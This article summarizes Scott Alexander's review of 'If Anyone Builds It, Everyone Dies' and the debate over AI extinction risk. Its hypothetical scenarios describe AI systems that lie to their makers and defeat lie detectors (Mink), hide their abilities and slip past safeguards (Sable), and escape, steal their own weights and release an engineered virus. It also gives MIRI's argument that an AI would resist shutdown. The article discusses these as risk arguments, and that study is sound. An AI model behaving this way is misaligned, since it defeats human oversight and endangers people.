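# Scott Alexander's review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

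## The book, the reviewer and the disagreement between them

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a 2025 book about the danger of artificial superintelligence, meaning an AI that is better than humans at nearly every mental task. Its authors, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argue that such a system would kill everyone, and they call for an international ban on building one. The American essayist Scott Alexander published *Book Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, on 11 September 2025, a few days before the book went on sale. Alexander also thinks that AI might destroy humanity, but he disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about how likely that is, how it would happen and what anyone should do in the meantime.

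### The book and its thesis

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small AI safety organisation in Berkeley, California, and Soares is its president. Transformer's *Book Review* recounts that Yudkowsky first set out to build a superhuman mind, then turned to safety research and public warnings once he saw how hard one would be to control. Little, Brown published the book in the United States on 16 September 2025, with the subtitle *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*.

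The book's title leaves out a condition. Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis, quoted in part in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*, is about a superintelligence that some group builds "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with anything like the present understanding of AI. This leaves room for a safe superintelligence later, based on a science that nobody has yet. The words "everyone dies" are unqualified and mean the whole human species. *Book Review* by Zvi Mowshowitz, another blogger who follows AI closely, spells out the thesis's qualifiers and proposes adding "probably" before "dies". Much of Alexander's disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares is about how much doubt to attach to that prediction.

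The book has three parts. In the first, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers grow modern AI systems more than they design them, adjusting billions of numbers until the outputs look right, and that this process gives no reliable control over what the system ends up wanting. They support this argument with an analogy to human evolution. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes the distinction between "hard calls" and "easy calls" that the book uses throughout. Anyone can predict that a strong chess program will beat a human, though nobody can predict which moves it will play. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise consider it an easy call that a superintelligence would defeat humanity, but a hard call how it would do so.

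The second part is a story in which an AI called Sable escapes its makers and eventually exterminates humanity. In the third part, the authors propose a treaty to stop further AI progress. They also give grounds for hope, pointing out that humanity got through the Cold War and stopped the destruction of the ozone layer.

### How MIRI came to write for the public

For most of its history MIRI did technical research on alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend. One dispute was with researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, who hoped that an AI unsure of what humans want would let them switch it off, since their decision would be a better guide than its own guess. In Alexander's account, MIRI replied that a capable AI could do better by refusing to shut down and studying people until it had no more uncertainty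 to resolve. It would then act on its conclusions, including any errors that its designers had built into the way it learns what people want.

By 2022, the people at MIRI had largely lost faith that research of this kind would succeed in time. On 1 April, Yudkowsky published a post, ostensibly an April Fool's joke, announcing a new strategy of "death with dignity". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes the post's opening claim that humanity is not going to solve the alignment problem or even try very hard. Alexander remarked that same month that the post added little to what Yudkowsky had already said about when to expect dangerous AI, but that its emotional framing had affected people.

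MIRI then formally changed direction, ranking policy and communications above research in a January 2024 strategy update. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that the organisation had grown more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and, relatively speaking, more hopeful that governments might agree to halt frontier AI development for a very long time. MIRI's *2024 Communications Strategy* (2024), published in May, has the heading "Shut it Down" and states the objective of convincing the major powers to stop frontier AI development worldwide, because MIRI believes nothing less will prevent the destruction of humanity.

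The book is a product of that strategy. MIRI's end-of-year update for 2024 lists it as forthcoming, alongside new teams for communications and technical governance (the study of how to monitor and enforce limits on AI). MIRI's spending was small by the standards of the AI industry, at between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, with $5.6 million projected for 2024. Its earlier output had mostly reached specialists and enthusiasts, so a book from a trade publisher was a new kind of project. MIRI (2025) later told prospective donors that the book and its publicity were some evidence of whether it could succeed at work outside its earlier expertise.

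### An interested reviewer

Alexander is not a neutral judge, and doesn't claim to be. Andy Matuschak's short note *Rationalist* lists him with Yudkowsky and Soares among the key people in the rationalist community. The rationalists are a loose movement of people who try to reason more carefully, often using probabilities, and many of them were concerned about the danger of AI long before that was respectable. Yudkowsky founded their main website, Less Wrong. Alexander has spent years explaining Yudkowsky's arguments to a wider audience, with long posts on Yudkowsky's debates with other researchers about how fast AI will improve and what kind of agent it will be.

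Alexander also has some loyalty to MIRI. In late 2023, Senator Chuck Schumer asked its chief executive for his p(doom), the field's slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI destroys or permanently disempowers humanity. In response, Alexander recalled that people had treated MIRI as a laughingstock around 2010, and said he was proud of everyone who had stuck with it. In July 2025 he told readers about the forthcoming book and added that those who supported the cause could help by pre-ordering it. Later that summer he passed on announcements at the request of the book's team.

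Other ties give him reasons to disagree with the authors. He helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI systems improve over a few years and gradually take over. He says in the review that he joined the project because he thought its team had learned to tell stories about superintelligence that did not sound like bad science fiction. So when he criticizes the Sable story, he is comparing it with a rival he helped write. He also says he has good relations with AI companies, whose central activity MIRI wants governments to stop. He discloses all of these ties, so readers can allow for them, though it is hard to say in which direction they should adjust.

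The review opens with a scene from 2024, when Alexander was making grants for AI safety and asked MIRI why he should fund it rather than its newer competitors. Some of them had a supply of Harvard graduates, and one had just recruited Geoffrey Hinton, perhaps the most celebrated scientist in the field, as a spokesman. MIRI's answer was "moral clarity".

### The two camps

Alexander uses that answer to divide AI safety into two camps. The larger one, in which he places himself, is uncertain and looking for the least bad partial measures. Its members can be called incrementalists. They expect AI to be an exciting and transformative technology, but see some chance, "5 or 15 or 30 percent", that it turns on humanity catastrophically. They also worry about milder bad outcomes, such as people slowly ceasing to matter, as kings and nobles did in the modern era. They assume that AI will arrive whatever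 they do, and suspect that too much delay would also be dangerous.

Their programme follows from this uncertainty. They want to keep AI companies honest and transparent, help the ones they consider responsible, such as Anthropic, stay competitive, and fund research into what goals AI systems have and how they interpret commands. They do not claim that these steps solve the problem, but aim to be in a good position later, when dangerous AI is close enough that people see the threat clearly and the public supports stronger action.

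In Alexander's telling, MIRI thinks the plausible gains from corporate responsibility, regulation and research are orders of magnitude too small, like a hard hat against an asteroid. He puts its estimate of the chance that AI wipes out humanity at about 95 to 99 percent, though this is his own reading because he finds MIRI evasive about the number. MIRI also doesn't count on a "warning shot", a visible accident or misdeed by an AI that stops short of catastrophe but moves governments to act. It therefore wants an immediate ban on all capabilities research, the work that makes AI systems more able, to be lifted only in some distant future when the prospects look better.

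These percentages may not measure the same thing. The book argues that everyone will die if someone builds a superintelligence by present methods, whereas a p(doom) normally also depends on whether anyone will build one. A person could accept the book's thesis completely and still give a p(doom) of 40 percent because they expect governments to step in. An overall figure of 95 percent or more would mean that MIRI expects its own campaign for a ban to fail. Alexander does not separate the two readings in his opening, which may explain some of the apparent disagreement between the camps. It cannot explain most of it, since incrementalists plainly do not think that building superintelligence means near-certain death.

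Differences in probability estimates also explain only part of the policy dispute. A 15 percent chance of human extinction is, on its face, ample reason to stop, just as a 15 percent chance of a crash is ample reason to ground an aircraft. Incrementalists don't draw that conclusion because of their other beliefs about the downsides of stopping and the value of waiting. Alexander set out his own version of these beliefs in an April 2023 post. He wrote that AI could kill everybody but could also end scarcity and most present problems, while a world without it seemed to him to be heading towards other disasters or dystopia. His ideal was ten or twenty years of very slow progress, with heavy spending on alignment throughout, before going ahead. He had already begun to worry that a political movement against AI might go too far and ban it forever.

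Alexander's position is closer to MIRI's than the opening of his review suggests. Both would welcome a long delay, and neither demands a permanent ban. But Alexander would go slowly for decades and then accept a good deal of remaining risk, whereas MIRI would wait for a realistic path to safety, however long that took.

The disagreement about warning shots may matter more than either of these. Saving political strength and preparing makes sense if a clear warning is coming, but otherwise it is just delay. In the same 2023 post, Alexander recalled that people in the field had long expected politicians to listen only after an AI disaster on the scale of a destroyed city. Instead, politicians began paying attention when OpenAI released GPT-4, a language model that was very good but had caused no such disaster. This surprised Alexander and led him to expect more from politics. The episode gives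 incrementalists some encouragement, since concern did grow as the technology improved. But it is weak evidence against MIRI, because attention from politicians falls far short of the worldwide halt that MIRI considers necessary.

### Two theories of persuasion

Alexander writes that each camp sincerely believes its position and does not want to change its message for public relations, but that each also happens to think its own message is better public relations. This observation shapes much of what he later says about the book.

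The incrementalists favour a cautious message because it preserves their access to universities, companies and governments, which prefer to deal with calm people who talk in moderate terms. MIRI favours candour because it believes the public is tired of evasive, pre-tested language and perhaps ready to rise up against AI if someone states the case without hedging. MIRI's January 2024 update supports Alexander's account of its reasoning. It described candour as a way of bringing MIRI's ideas into the "Overton window", the range of positions that people treat as fit for serious discussion. MIRI accepted that some people might discount it or stop inviting it to meetings for a time, and counted on a lasting reputation for straight talk.

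Both camps should be a little suspicious that their sincere opinion is also the one they think best serves their cause, since few people enjoy discovering otherwise. Both could also be right, because they have different audiences in mind. A civil servant drafting a disclosure rule may respond to a different tone than a voter who has never thought about AI. The two approaches could still undermine each other if officials associated every warning about AI with the most extreme one, or if the public took the moderates' calm as a sign that nothing was seriously wrong. Neither theory had been tested much on a general audience before September 2025, when MIRI attempted to do so with the book. Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible*, an unfavourable review in the magazine *Asterisk*, also takes the book's intended readers to be the majority who have never followed the field's internal debates.

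### The course of the review

Alexander describes the camps in part I. In part II he gives his own short version of the case for worry and considers why so many people dismiss it. Part III covers how Yudkowsky and Soares make that case. In part IV he retells the Sable story and says he dislikes it mainly because it depends on a sudden jump in ability that he finds poorly justified. From part V on he discusses the treaty and whether a book this blunt can sway the public.

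Alexander likes the book more than his objections suggest. He calls himself a "boring moderate" with a p(doom) below 25 percent, and the book doesn't persuade him to share Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty. But he finds it impressive, credits Soares with tempering Yudkowsky's habit of dwelling on the stupidity of his opponents, and says he would be comfortable recommending it to ordinary people as an introduction. Others in the field reached a similar verdict. *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, rejects the book's thesis and considers its recommendations poor, but still happily endorses it for laypeople.

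## How the review judges the case that AI would turn on us

Alexander gives his own case for worry before he judges the book's. He argues that AI systems are becoming more capable and that alignment is hard, because nobody yet knows how to give an AI a precise set of goals. If both stay true for long enough, people will eventually create a superintelligence that can "run circles around us" and whose aims they did not choose. Alexander offers this as a serious possibility, not a proof. He then asks why so many people who hear the argument dismiss it.

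### The rule against speculative catastrophes

He says this is because people hear too many arguments of this type. Campaigners warn about collapsing birth rates, dying bees and falling sperm counts. Others say that a political movement they dislike is about to destroy liberal society for good, and that only desperate measures can stop it. Each warning has a large literature for and against it, which few outsiders will ever read. Its proponents add that it is hard to be more than 90 percent sure they are wrong, and that even a 5 or 10 percent risk would justify changing everything.

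Alexander writes that, in practice, most people shrug, decide that the danger is still unproven, and plan to keep an eye on it. If someone demands a justification, sophisticated people build probabilistic models, and everyone else struggles to find a reason. Alexander calls the reasons they find "insane moon arguments", such as that nobody is ever allowed to say that something will destroy humanity, or that nobody can assert anything without mathematical proof. These arguments are terrible, but the habit they defend may still be sensible.

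Invented numbers help explain why. Suppose that twelve unrelated groups each warn of a different catastrophe, and each has a 5 percent chance of being right. The chance that all twelve are wrong is 0.95^12, or about 54 percent, so people who ignore every warning have about a 46 percent chance of missing a real disaster. But people who act on every warning should expect to respond to about eleven false alarms. If each response means overturning the economy or suspending elections, the responses could easily do more harm than the disasters. Precautions that require little sacrifice might be worth taking against all twelve.

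Alexander's main example in favour of the rule is overpopulation, a catastrophe that never came. Fear of it led to the forced sterilisation of millions, and he thinks a truly serious global response would have been orders of magnitude worse. His main example against the rule is the period when COVID was still confined to China. The virus had already broken through every plausible form of containment, yet the media kept reassuring people that a pandemic was "speculative", or saying that worrying about one would distract from present problems such as anti-Chinese racism. The United States was unprepared when the virus arrived, and it panicked.

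The COVID example also shows a weakness of watchful waiting, which works only if firm evidence arrives in time to use it. In an earlier post about the origins of the virus, Alexander reported a debater's figure of one doubling about every three and a half days. At that rate, a government that waits four weeks for better evidence faces an outbreak 256 times as large. Alexander thinks people similarly need to pre-empt superintelligence, since they may not get to react once it exists.

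Alexander concludes that a convincing book would spend less time on why AI is improving or why alignment is hard, and more on why the usual rule shouldn't apply here. Yudkowsky and Soares do part of this, writing that history is full of catastrophic risks that people minimised or ignored, from leaded petrol to Chornobyl. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) responds with failed predictions, including Malthus's population apocalypse, the Y2K computer bug and Yudkowsky's own claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". Y2K is a questionable example, since programmers spent years fixing the bug beforehand. The Guardian's reviewer concedes that someone who keeps predicting doom can still be right. These examples can't settle much, because neither side counts all the warnings people have made, true and false.

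Alexander doesn't claim to have a conclusive answer either. He appeals to practical wisdom, which leads a person to call an ambulance for blood pouring from the eyes but not for a twinge in the toe. On that basis, he thinks society invests too little in preventing apocalypses generally, and that AI deserves more concern than sperm counts do. In his view, the response to overpopulation was wrong because it was violent and illiberal, not because people prepared for an apparent danger.

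Alexander then applies the analysis to himself. A sceptic could say that he learned about AI in his twenties, when everyone needs a crusade, and now has no room for a second one. On this account, he briefly looks at the sperm-count literature, decides it isn't worth worrying about, and is surprised when older people do the same with AI. This is a fair point about motives, but it doesn't show which of the two dismissals is correct.

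### Evolution and the chatbot Mink

Alexander says he isn't sure whether Yudkowsky and Soares do better than his own "wishy-washy" account. They mostly make the same standard case, with better writing and more parables. One parable, which he quotes at length, is about how hard it would have been to guess from the look of early hominids what their intelligence would let them do. In it, gods compete over a planet-sized game board, each sponsoring a form of life. The god of the hominids announces that its victory is near, which confuses the other gods. The scorpion-god points out that hominids have no armour, claws or poison, and the redwood-god can't see how an ape's metabolism would ever produce rocket fuel.

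The book concentrates on a different step, the claim that a powerful AI would end up misaligned. Its main comparison is between AI training and human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread an organism's genes, but it gave people a mix of drives, such as hunger, lust and a concern for status, rather than an overriding desire to spread their genes. Those drives had tended to lead to surviving children in the places where people's ancestors lived. They now lead people to study quantum gravity, seek enlightenment, found companies or take fentanyl. Many people use contraception, and some join monasteries that require celibacy.

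A selection process acts on behaviour, and many different motives can produce the same behaviour during selection, so nothing ensures that the resulting motive is the one an observer would consider right. When conditions change, those motives no longer lead to the same behaviour. Contraceptives, for example, let people satisfy their desire for sex without having children. AI training also works by rewarding behaviour. Engineers might train a system to follow commands, score well on a benchmark or keep users engaged, and end up with one that wants something else that happened to coincide with success during training. Alexander adds that people can explain in hindsight how selection for reproduction led to billion-dollar startups, but nobody could have predicted it beforehand.

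Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a chatbot called Mink, whose makers train it to maximise user engagement. They describe what it would do as a superintelligence in four versions, each with a larger "complication" in how its wants relate to its training:

- With no complications, Mink wants exactly what its makers trained it for. It puts people in cages and forces them to chat all day while expressing delight.
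- With one minor complication, it prefers artificial chat partners to real ones, as some men prefer anime characters to women. It kills everyone and talks to AIs that it has built to be perfectly engaged.
- With one modest complication, certain strange inputs set off its engagement detector more strongly than any conversation, as opioids do to the human sense of reward. It has its artificial partners send it gibberish for eternity.
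- With one big complication, it likes its partners angry. There is no good reason for this, any more than there is for the peacock's enormous tail.

They think the first version is too simple to happen, and expect a real system to have many complications of different sizes. They include the last version because they think no sensible forecast of how far evolution might miss would have included the humans it actually produced.

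The order of the stories also helps show how misalignment leads to extinction. In the first version, people survive, though horribly, because Mink still needs them. In the second, which has only a minor complication, they die because Mink has found something that serves its purpose better than a living person does. The prediction that everyone dies therefore requires that people are not the best means to whatever the AI wants and that the AI doesn't value their survival for its own sake, but not that its wishes are bizarre or hostile. An AI that had absorbed even a modest concern for human life might behave differently, and the comparison with evolution doesn't rule out such an AI.

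During training, Mink gives no sign of any of this. It says that it wants good conversations with people, because that answer keeps its makers happy, and it tries to defeat any lie detector they use on it. It may not even know that it is lying, just as someone who had never heard of opioids would sincerely say that she wanted ordinary things and not heroin.

Alexander thinks Yudkowsky and Soares do "a remarkably good job" with this part of the argument, but he questions where they direct their effort. He asks in passing whether misalignment is the step that most people doubt. A reader who expects AI progress to stall, or who applies the rule against speculative catastrophes, could accept the book's whole Mink example and still not worry. The book has a chapter on other objections, but Alexander finds it out of date. Mowshowitz is more satisfied with the book and considers it the best long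 explanation of why everyone would die. He also calls Alexander's review very good, though he plans to argue with some of its lines.

### Parables and evidence

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of the AI company Mechanize, have a personal interest in the argument because their critics tell them that their work will destroy the world. They chose to answer the book because it is the closest thing AI safety has to an agreed text. They complain that a title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* leads readers to expect plenty of evidence, but that Yudkowsky and Soares supply vague theory illustrated by long parables and analogies. They also object that the theory makes no testable predictions.

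This point has some merit. Human evolution is a single case, and it differs from AI training in ways that could matter a great deal. Natural selection had no foresight and could not examine a brain, notice an unwanted drive and correct it, whereas engineers can at least try to do this with an AI. Early humans also had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could not make them want it, but a language model reads a vast amount about what people value, much of it before anyone trains it to behave well. The usual reply is that an AI could know what its makers want without wanting it, just as a biologist can understand natural selection and still use contraception. That is true, but the biologist learned about natural selection long after acquiring her drives, and it is less clear what happens when the knowledge comes first.

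Defenders of the book can fairly say that nobody will be able to observe a misaligned superintelligence until it is too late, so some of the argument has to rest on reasoning. The difficulty with Mink is that good behaviour in training is almost no evidence of safety, because a safe system and a dangerous one would both display it. If that were the whole theory, Barnett and colleagues would be right that no present-day result could count against it. But the theory also has implications for weaker systems, which would be less able to deceive. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, training should often produce behaviour that looks correct in the situations engineers trained for and goes wrong elsewhere, and researchers can check that.

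Kraus makes a milder criticism in the legal publication Lawfare, treating the case as resting on three unsettled questions rather than as having no evidence at all. This criticism fits a reader who considers the danger real but can't see how anyone could be nearly certain of it. An analogy showing that training can miss its target falls well short of establishing the "almost certainly" that McAleese's *IABIED Book Review* (2026) finds in the book's thesis.

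Another doubt is whether AI systems will want anything. In a 2023 essay, *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)*, Alexander considered the possibility that 999 out of 1,000 training runs produce "a dumb bucket of heuristics" and one produces a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve some goal. That goal may not be the one its makers intended. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a system that is good at hard tasks will also want things, if only in the sense that it steers persistently towards an outcome.

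Miller, who reviewed the book for the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, later reposted the review with an update on this point. The update describes an experiment in which models assessed a set of work and judged it positively about 74 percent of the time. When the experimenters told models with no memory of the first round that positive judgments would lead to "punishment", the figure fell to 3 percent for the same work. Miller concludes that these models act on the consequences they expect, which is "not yet a goal" but a hint of one.

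The drop is striking, but it has less worrying possible explanations. A model might take the mention of punishment as a hint about which answer the experimenters want, or might imitate how a person in that position would write. Either would make it responsive to its instructions without giving it a purpose like Mink's, which lasts from one conversation to the next. For someone relying on the model's judgments, the result is bad whatever the cause.

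### How far alignment training carries over

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026), from Anthropic, provides more direct evidence on the evolution analogy. The researchers trained older Claude models in several ways and measured how they then behaved. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour to about zero on a test of fictional dilemmas, even though giving advice is a different task from acting. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why. Training on cases that closely resembled the test raised scores on the test but not on separate audits.

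That last result roughly fits the evolution analogy, since the model seems to have learned little beyond the exam. The other results are more encouraging because they suggest that what a model learns depends on how engineers train it. Engineers can compare training methods and keep the better one, which natural selection never did.

Lindsey is less optimistic about the general situation in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), written for the Anthropic group that studies what happens inside models. Alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The group has made progress on translating a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic uses monitors based on such tools. These are about the closest existing thing to the lie detectors in the Mink story, but the group does not consider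 them reliable enough to be a main defence.

Both findings concern systems that their makers can still test and retrain. Yudkowsky and Soares could point out that Mink would also score zero on a test of misbehaviour. Even so, the results weaken the simplest form of the analogy, in which training for good behaviour produces aims with no dependable relation to it. They don't support the opposite view that alignment is easy, and they give a moderate like Alexander little reason to change his position.

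### How sure anyone should be

In the 2023 essay, Alexander put his p(doom) at around 33 percent, though he admitted that he went back and forth more than he could justify. In the review he put it at under 25 percent. That is only an upper limit, so it shows that he had become somewhat less worried but not by how much. He has kept returning to the subject. In the months after the review, the Astral Codex Ten Podcast carried his essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, which is about safety in the sense of "long-term concerns about alignment and hostile superintelligence".

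Many people reach a moderate estimate of the risk by treating disaster as a series of steps that must all happen. If there are five steps, and each is 80 percent likely given the ones before it, the chance of all five is only about 33 percent. A commentator called Nostream used similar reasoning to reach 10 to 20 percent, arguing that accepting any one of several objections to the book is enough to lower the risk. Mowshowitz replies in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that this mistakes one path to disaster for the only one. Preventing one step helps much less if the same disaster can happen another way.

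Alexander had discussed a similar mistake in his post on the origins of COVID. One debater argued that odds as extreme as 10,000 to one are rarely justified outside well-understood fields, because the argument behind them might be wrong. Alexander agreed, but warned that a person who lists a hundred reasons the sun might not rise can end up doubting that it will. Someone who lists enough reasons an AI catastrophe might not happen can underestimate the risk in the same way.

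Uncertainty also counts against great confidence that things will go well. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* replies to a blogger who had called Yudkowsky and Soares overconfident. It points out that the blogger is himself more confident of a good outcome than the average expert, and vastly more so than Alexander, whom he respects. *I enjoyed most of IABIED* rejects the book's near-certainty for the more specific reason that the path from present systems to superintelligence will offer several opportunities to reduce the risk. If so, much depends on how long that path is and whether anyone would notice the danger along the way.

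## The extinction story and the dispute over sudden jumps

How suddenly an AI becomes dangerous partly determines whether anyone would notice the danger in time. In the second part of the book, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine the change taking one night. Alexander likes this part least, because of the sudden jump and because he finds the plot needlessly wild.

### The story of Sable

In the near future, an AI company finishes training a reasoning model, Sable. Alexander calls the company DeepAI, but it is named Galvanic in the published book. Sable has a lasting memory and reasons in strings of numbers instead of words. It also follows a "parallel scaling law", so it performs better the more machines it runs on at once. Companies already run many copies of a model side by side, but those copies work separately and have to send each other messages. The book compares Sable to "200,000 brains sharing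 memories and what they learn", as quoted in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Galvanic tests Sable by running it for sixteen hours on 200,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. The test gives Sable hard math problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. Sable takes more than a trillion steps of thought. If each step were one English word, a person would need about 14,000 years to think them all.

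SuperSummary's study guide to the book gives the rest of the plot. Sable spends only part of the night on mathematics and the remainder gaining knowledge and improving how it thinks. Its thinking changes so much that Galvanic's safeguards no longer detect dangerous reasoning. Sable concludes that it could achieve more if it escaped. It could prove the Riemann hypothesis, but it solves lesser problems instead to avoid attention. Galvanic then trains the model further on the night's work, which passes Sable's plans on to later copies. Within days, the company releases the model to corporate customers.

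The copies find each other, steal the file that contains the trained model, and set up a version that nobody supervises. Over the following months, they collect money and human helpers, then sabotage rival companies. Sable still needs people to run the power stations and data centres, so it doesn't try to kill everyone. It releases an engineered virus that feels like a light cold but gives its victims an average of twelve kinds of cancer a month later. Only AI can design treatments fast enough, so humanity turns nearly all its computing power over to Sable and replaces the dead workers with AI and robots. A tenth of the world's population dies in the first six months.

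Three years after the test, Sable understands its own workings well enough to improve itself without changing what it wants. It becomes a superintelligence and no longer needs people. It either kills those who remain deliberately or lets them die as a side effect of its industry, for example when waste heat boils the oceans. The jump Alexander objects to comes much earlier, on the first night, when Sable becomes able to outwit its makers.

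### The case against parallel scaling

Alexander writes that the parallel scaling technique feels like a deus ex machina, a plot device added to get the required ending. As far as he knows, nothing like it exists. He doesn't find it especially implausible, but it makes the story follow MIRI's expectation that a single AI will turn from safe to dangerous at a particular moment. Moderates expect many competing AIs to improve over several years.

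Alexander argues that if Yudkowsky and Soares think something like parallel scaling is likely, this is their "crux" with everyone else, the belief that explains the disagreement, and they should spend more time defending it. If they don't, he can't see why they introduced it "besides to rig the game in their favor". *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a supporter's reply to Collier, praises Alexander's review for probing the disagreements without losing sight of the big picture.

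Yudkowsky and Soares write on the book's website, in *Why did you pick this setup?*, that they chose the setup because it is "plausible and easy to write", since a story that starts soon needs fewer invented details. In one of the alternatives they list, no breakthrough comes, AI spreads gradually through the economy, and people patch each problem as it appears. Life is mostly fine until an ordinary Tuesday, when the AIs have become strong enough to push humanity aside if they work together. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they say they aimed for an especially slow scenario and could plausibly have let Sable leap straight from the first night to superintelligence.

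This is a fair answer to the charge that the story is rigged, but it doesn't resolve the main disagreement. Incrementalists already expect something like the gradual opening, but they doubt that it must end with that Tuesday. Yudkowsky and Soares say their case rests on the arguments in the first part of the book, but those arguments are mainly about how little control training gives over an AI's aims, and much less about what people could learn from several years of living with weaker systems.

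People outside MIRI had considered jumps of this general kind before. *Hardware Hedging*, a 2024 piece on the website of the writer Gwern Branwen, discusses a possible breakthrough after which models would become much more intelligent as soon as they had more computing power. Parallel scaling therefore looks less like something made up for the story, though this doesn't show that such a breakthrough is likely.

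The video channel AI in Context told the story without the breakthrough in a 40-minute video. Its Sable reasons in words, runs as many separate copies and retrains itself, much as a scaled-up version of a present language model might. AI in Context made these changes partly for simplicity and partly to stay close to existing technology. It says it isn't criticizing the book's realism, but that a dangerous situation may not require a major breakthrough. The retelling weakens Alexander's claim that the rest of the plot follows from assuming one. However, it is still about one company's AI escaping, rather than the gradual progress and many AIs that he expects.

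### Sable and *AI 2027*

Alexander thinks a scenario about superintelligence should be like *The Martian*, in which everything seems oddly normal given the technology, rather than like *Star Wars*. His model for such a story is *AI 2027*, which he helped to write and praises as "a boring story". Its plot differs from the book's at nearly every stage.

| Stage | The Sable story | *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|
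| Growth in ability | One new technique and one overnight run | A series of models, each of which speeds up work on the next |
| Misalignment | Shows itself within hours | Develops gradually during internal testing |
| Chance to notice | Galvanic sees nothing wrong | The company has a little time to catch early signs |
| Release | Copies carry Sable's plan to customers | The company releases its AI for the usual business reasons |
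| Gaining control | Theft, manipulation and an epidemic | People hand over the economy because it makes economic sense |
| Outcome | The AI no longer needs people, and they die | The same, if the race between companies and countries continues |

The endings are more alike than Alexander's contrast suggests. In the version of *AI 2027* in which the race continues, the AI also kills people with biological weapons, but by then it has already won, whereas Sable uses a disease to gain power. A reader who finds engineered plagues hard to believe could still accept most of *AI 2027*, but not the middle of the Sable story.

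Readers on Less Wrong argued over how far apart the scenarios are in the discussion under *The title is reasonable*, a post defending the book. The book's defender considered Sable's first night ordinary scaling. On this view, graphs of AI progress look smooth because they add up many small jumps. The defender compared parallel scaling to chain-of-thought, in which a model reasons at length before answering, since that was also new once. When a technique works on a small scale, companies usually try it with at least twice as much computing power, and the defender argued that one of those steps will eventually improve a model more than its safeguards can handle.

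A critic in the same discussion agreed with much of this but expected the company to find a poor version of parallel scaling first, then measure and tune it. Each intermediate version would be a chance to look for problems. If the final run used a thousand times as much computing power as the first successful trial, a company that doubled the computing power each time would have about ten such chances, while one that went straight to the final run would have none.

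The critic also noticed how little Galvanic knows about its own product. Galvanic's engineers are impressed by some modest theorems, though Sable could have proved the Riemann hypothesis. At the critic's assumed price of $2 to $4 per GPU-hour, the whole run would cost roughly $6 million to $13 million. A system that capable at that price would be useful for many kinds of work, and slightly weaker ones should already have changed the world. Yet no other AI does anything important in the story.

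The critic guessed that the Sable story was among the 15 percent of plausible futures with the largest jumps, while *AI 2027* was in the top 35 percent. By that estimate, Sable's jump is unusual but not outlandish. The size of the jumps is separate from the overall speed of progress, since AI could improve very fast through many visible steps, or hardly improve for ten years and then leap overnight. The critic put *AI 2027* in the fastest fifth of expected futures, but the Sable story has no date, so its overall speed is unclear. The critic thought smaller jumps would reduce the risk substantially but would not make the situation safe.

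### The sharp left turn and the value of a gradual path

Alexander thinks Yudkowsky and Soares really do expect one AI to "wake up" too quickly for anyone to notice. He has argued with them about it before and says he still doesn't understand why they expect this, so he refers readers to their essay on the "sharp left turn".

Soares used that phrase in 2022 for the point when an AI's abilities begin to carry over to many new kinds of problem, but the training that kept its behaviour acceptable does not. He expects this because bad reasoning leads to failures that reveal the mistake. An engineer who misunderstands steel will see bridges fall, and what she learns will help her with other structures. Nothing corrects an AI's aims in the same way, because it can reason soundly while pursuing the wrong goal. Soares's main example is again human evolution, which made people clever enough to reach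 the Moon without making them care more about spreading their genes.

The gap between an AI's abilities and its aims could exist without any sudden jump. Its abilities might spread to new fields over ten years while its good behaviour fails to keep up. Alexander is mostly puzzled about why this should happen too fast for people to respond.

Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety group Redwood Research, centres his review, *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, on this question. He is very sympathetic to the claim that a superintelligence built with present techniques, in a world like today's, would kill everyone. His "big complication" is that superintelligence might arrive decades from now, after powerful AIs have been around for a while and researchers have become used to seeing them misbehave. To keep their conclusion, Yudkowsky and Soares need to show that none of these changes would matter, and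 Shlegeris says the book contains almost nothing on this. He points readers to an exchange between Alexander and Yudkowsky on the same subject, and to a discussion he and his colleagues had with people at MIRI.

In the discussion with Shlegeris, Yudkowsky denied that gradual progress solves the problem. He compared it to raising a dragon in a city. A keeper may have years of experience with a small dragon, but at some point it becomes strong enough to burn the city down, and the keeper's methods then have to work on the first try. This is true whether the dragon takes a day or a decade to grow, and even if there are a hundred dragons with different owners.

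Shlegeris accepted that nobody can remove all the risk from that step, but he did not think this meant the methods would probably fail. He distinguished the level of ability at which AIs start wanting to take over from the level at which they could succeed. If they start wanting to long before they could succeed, researchers can study the problem in systems too weak to do much harm. If they start only long after that point, people will have very capable AIs that are not working against them and can help with alignment. The situation is worst when the two levels are close together, and a sudden jump makes that more likely. One of MIRI's critics in the discussion thought that three years with AIs of nearly human ability would make a takeover about a third as likely.

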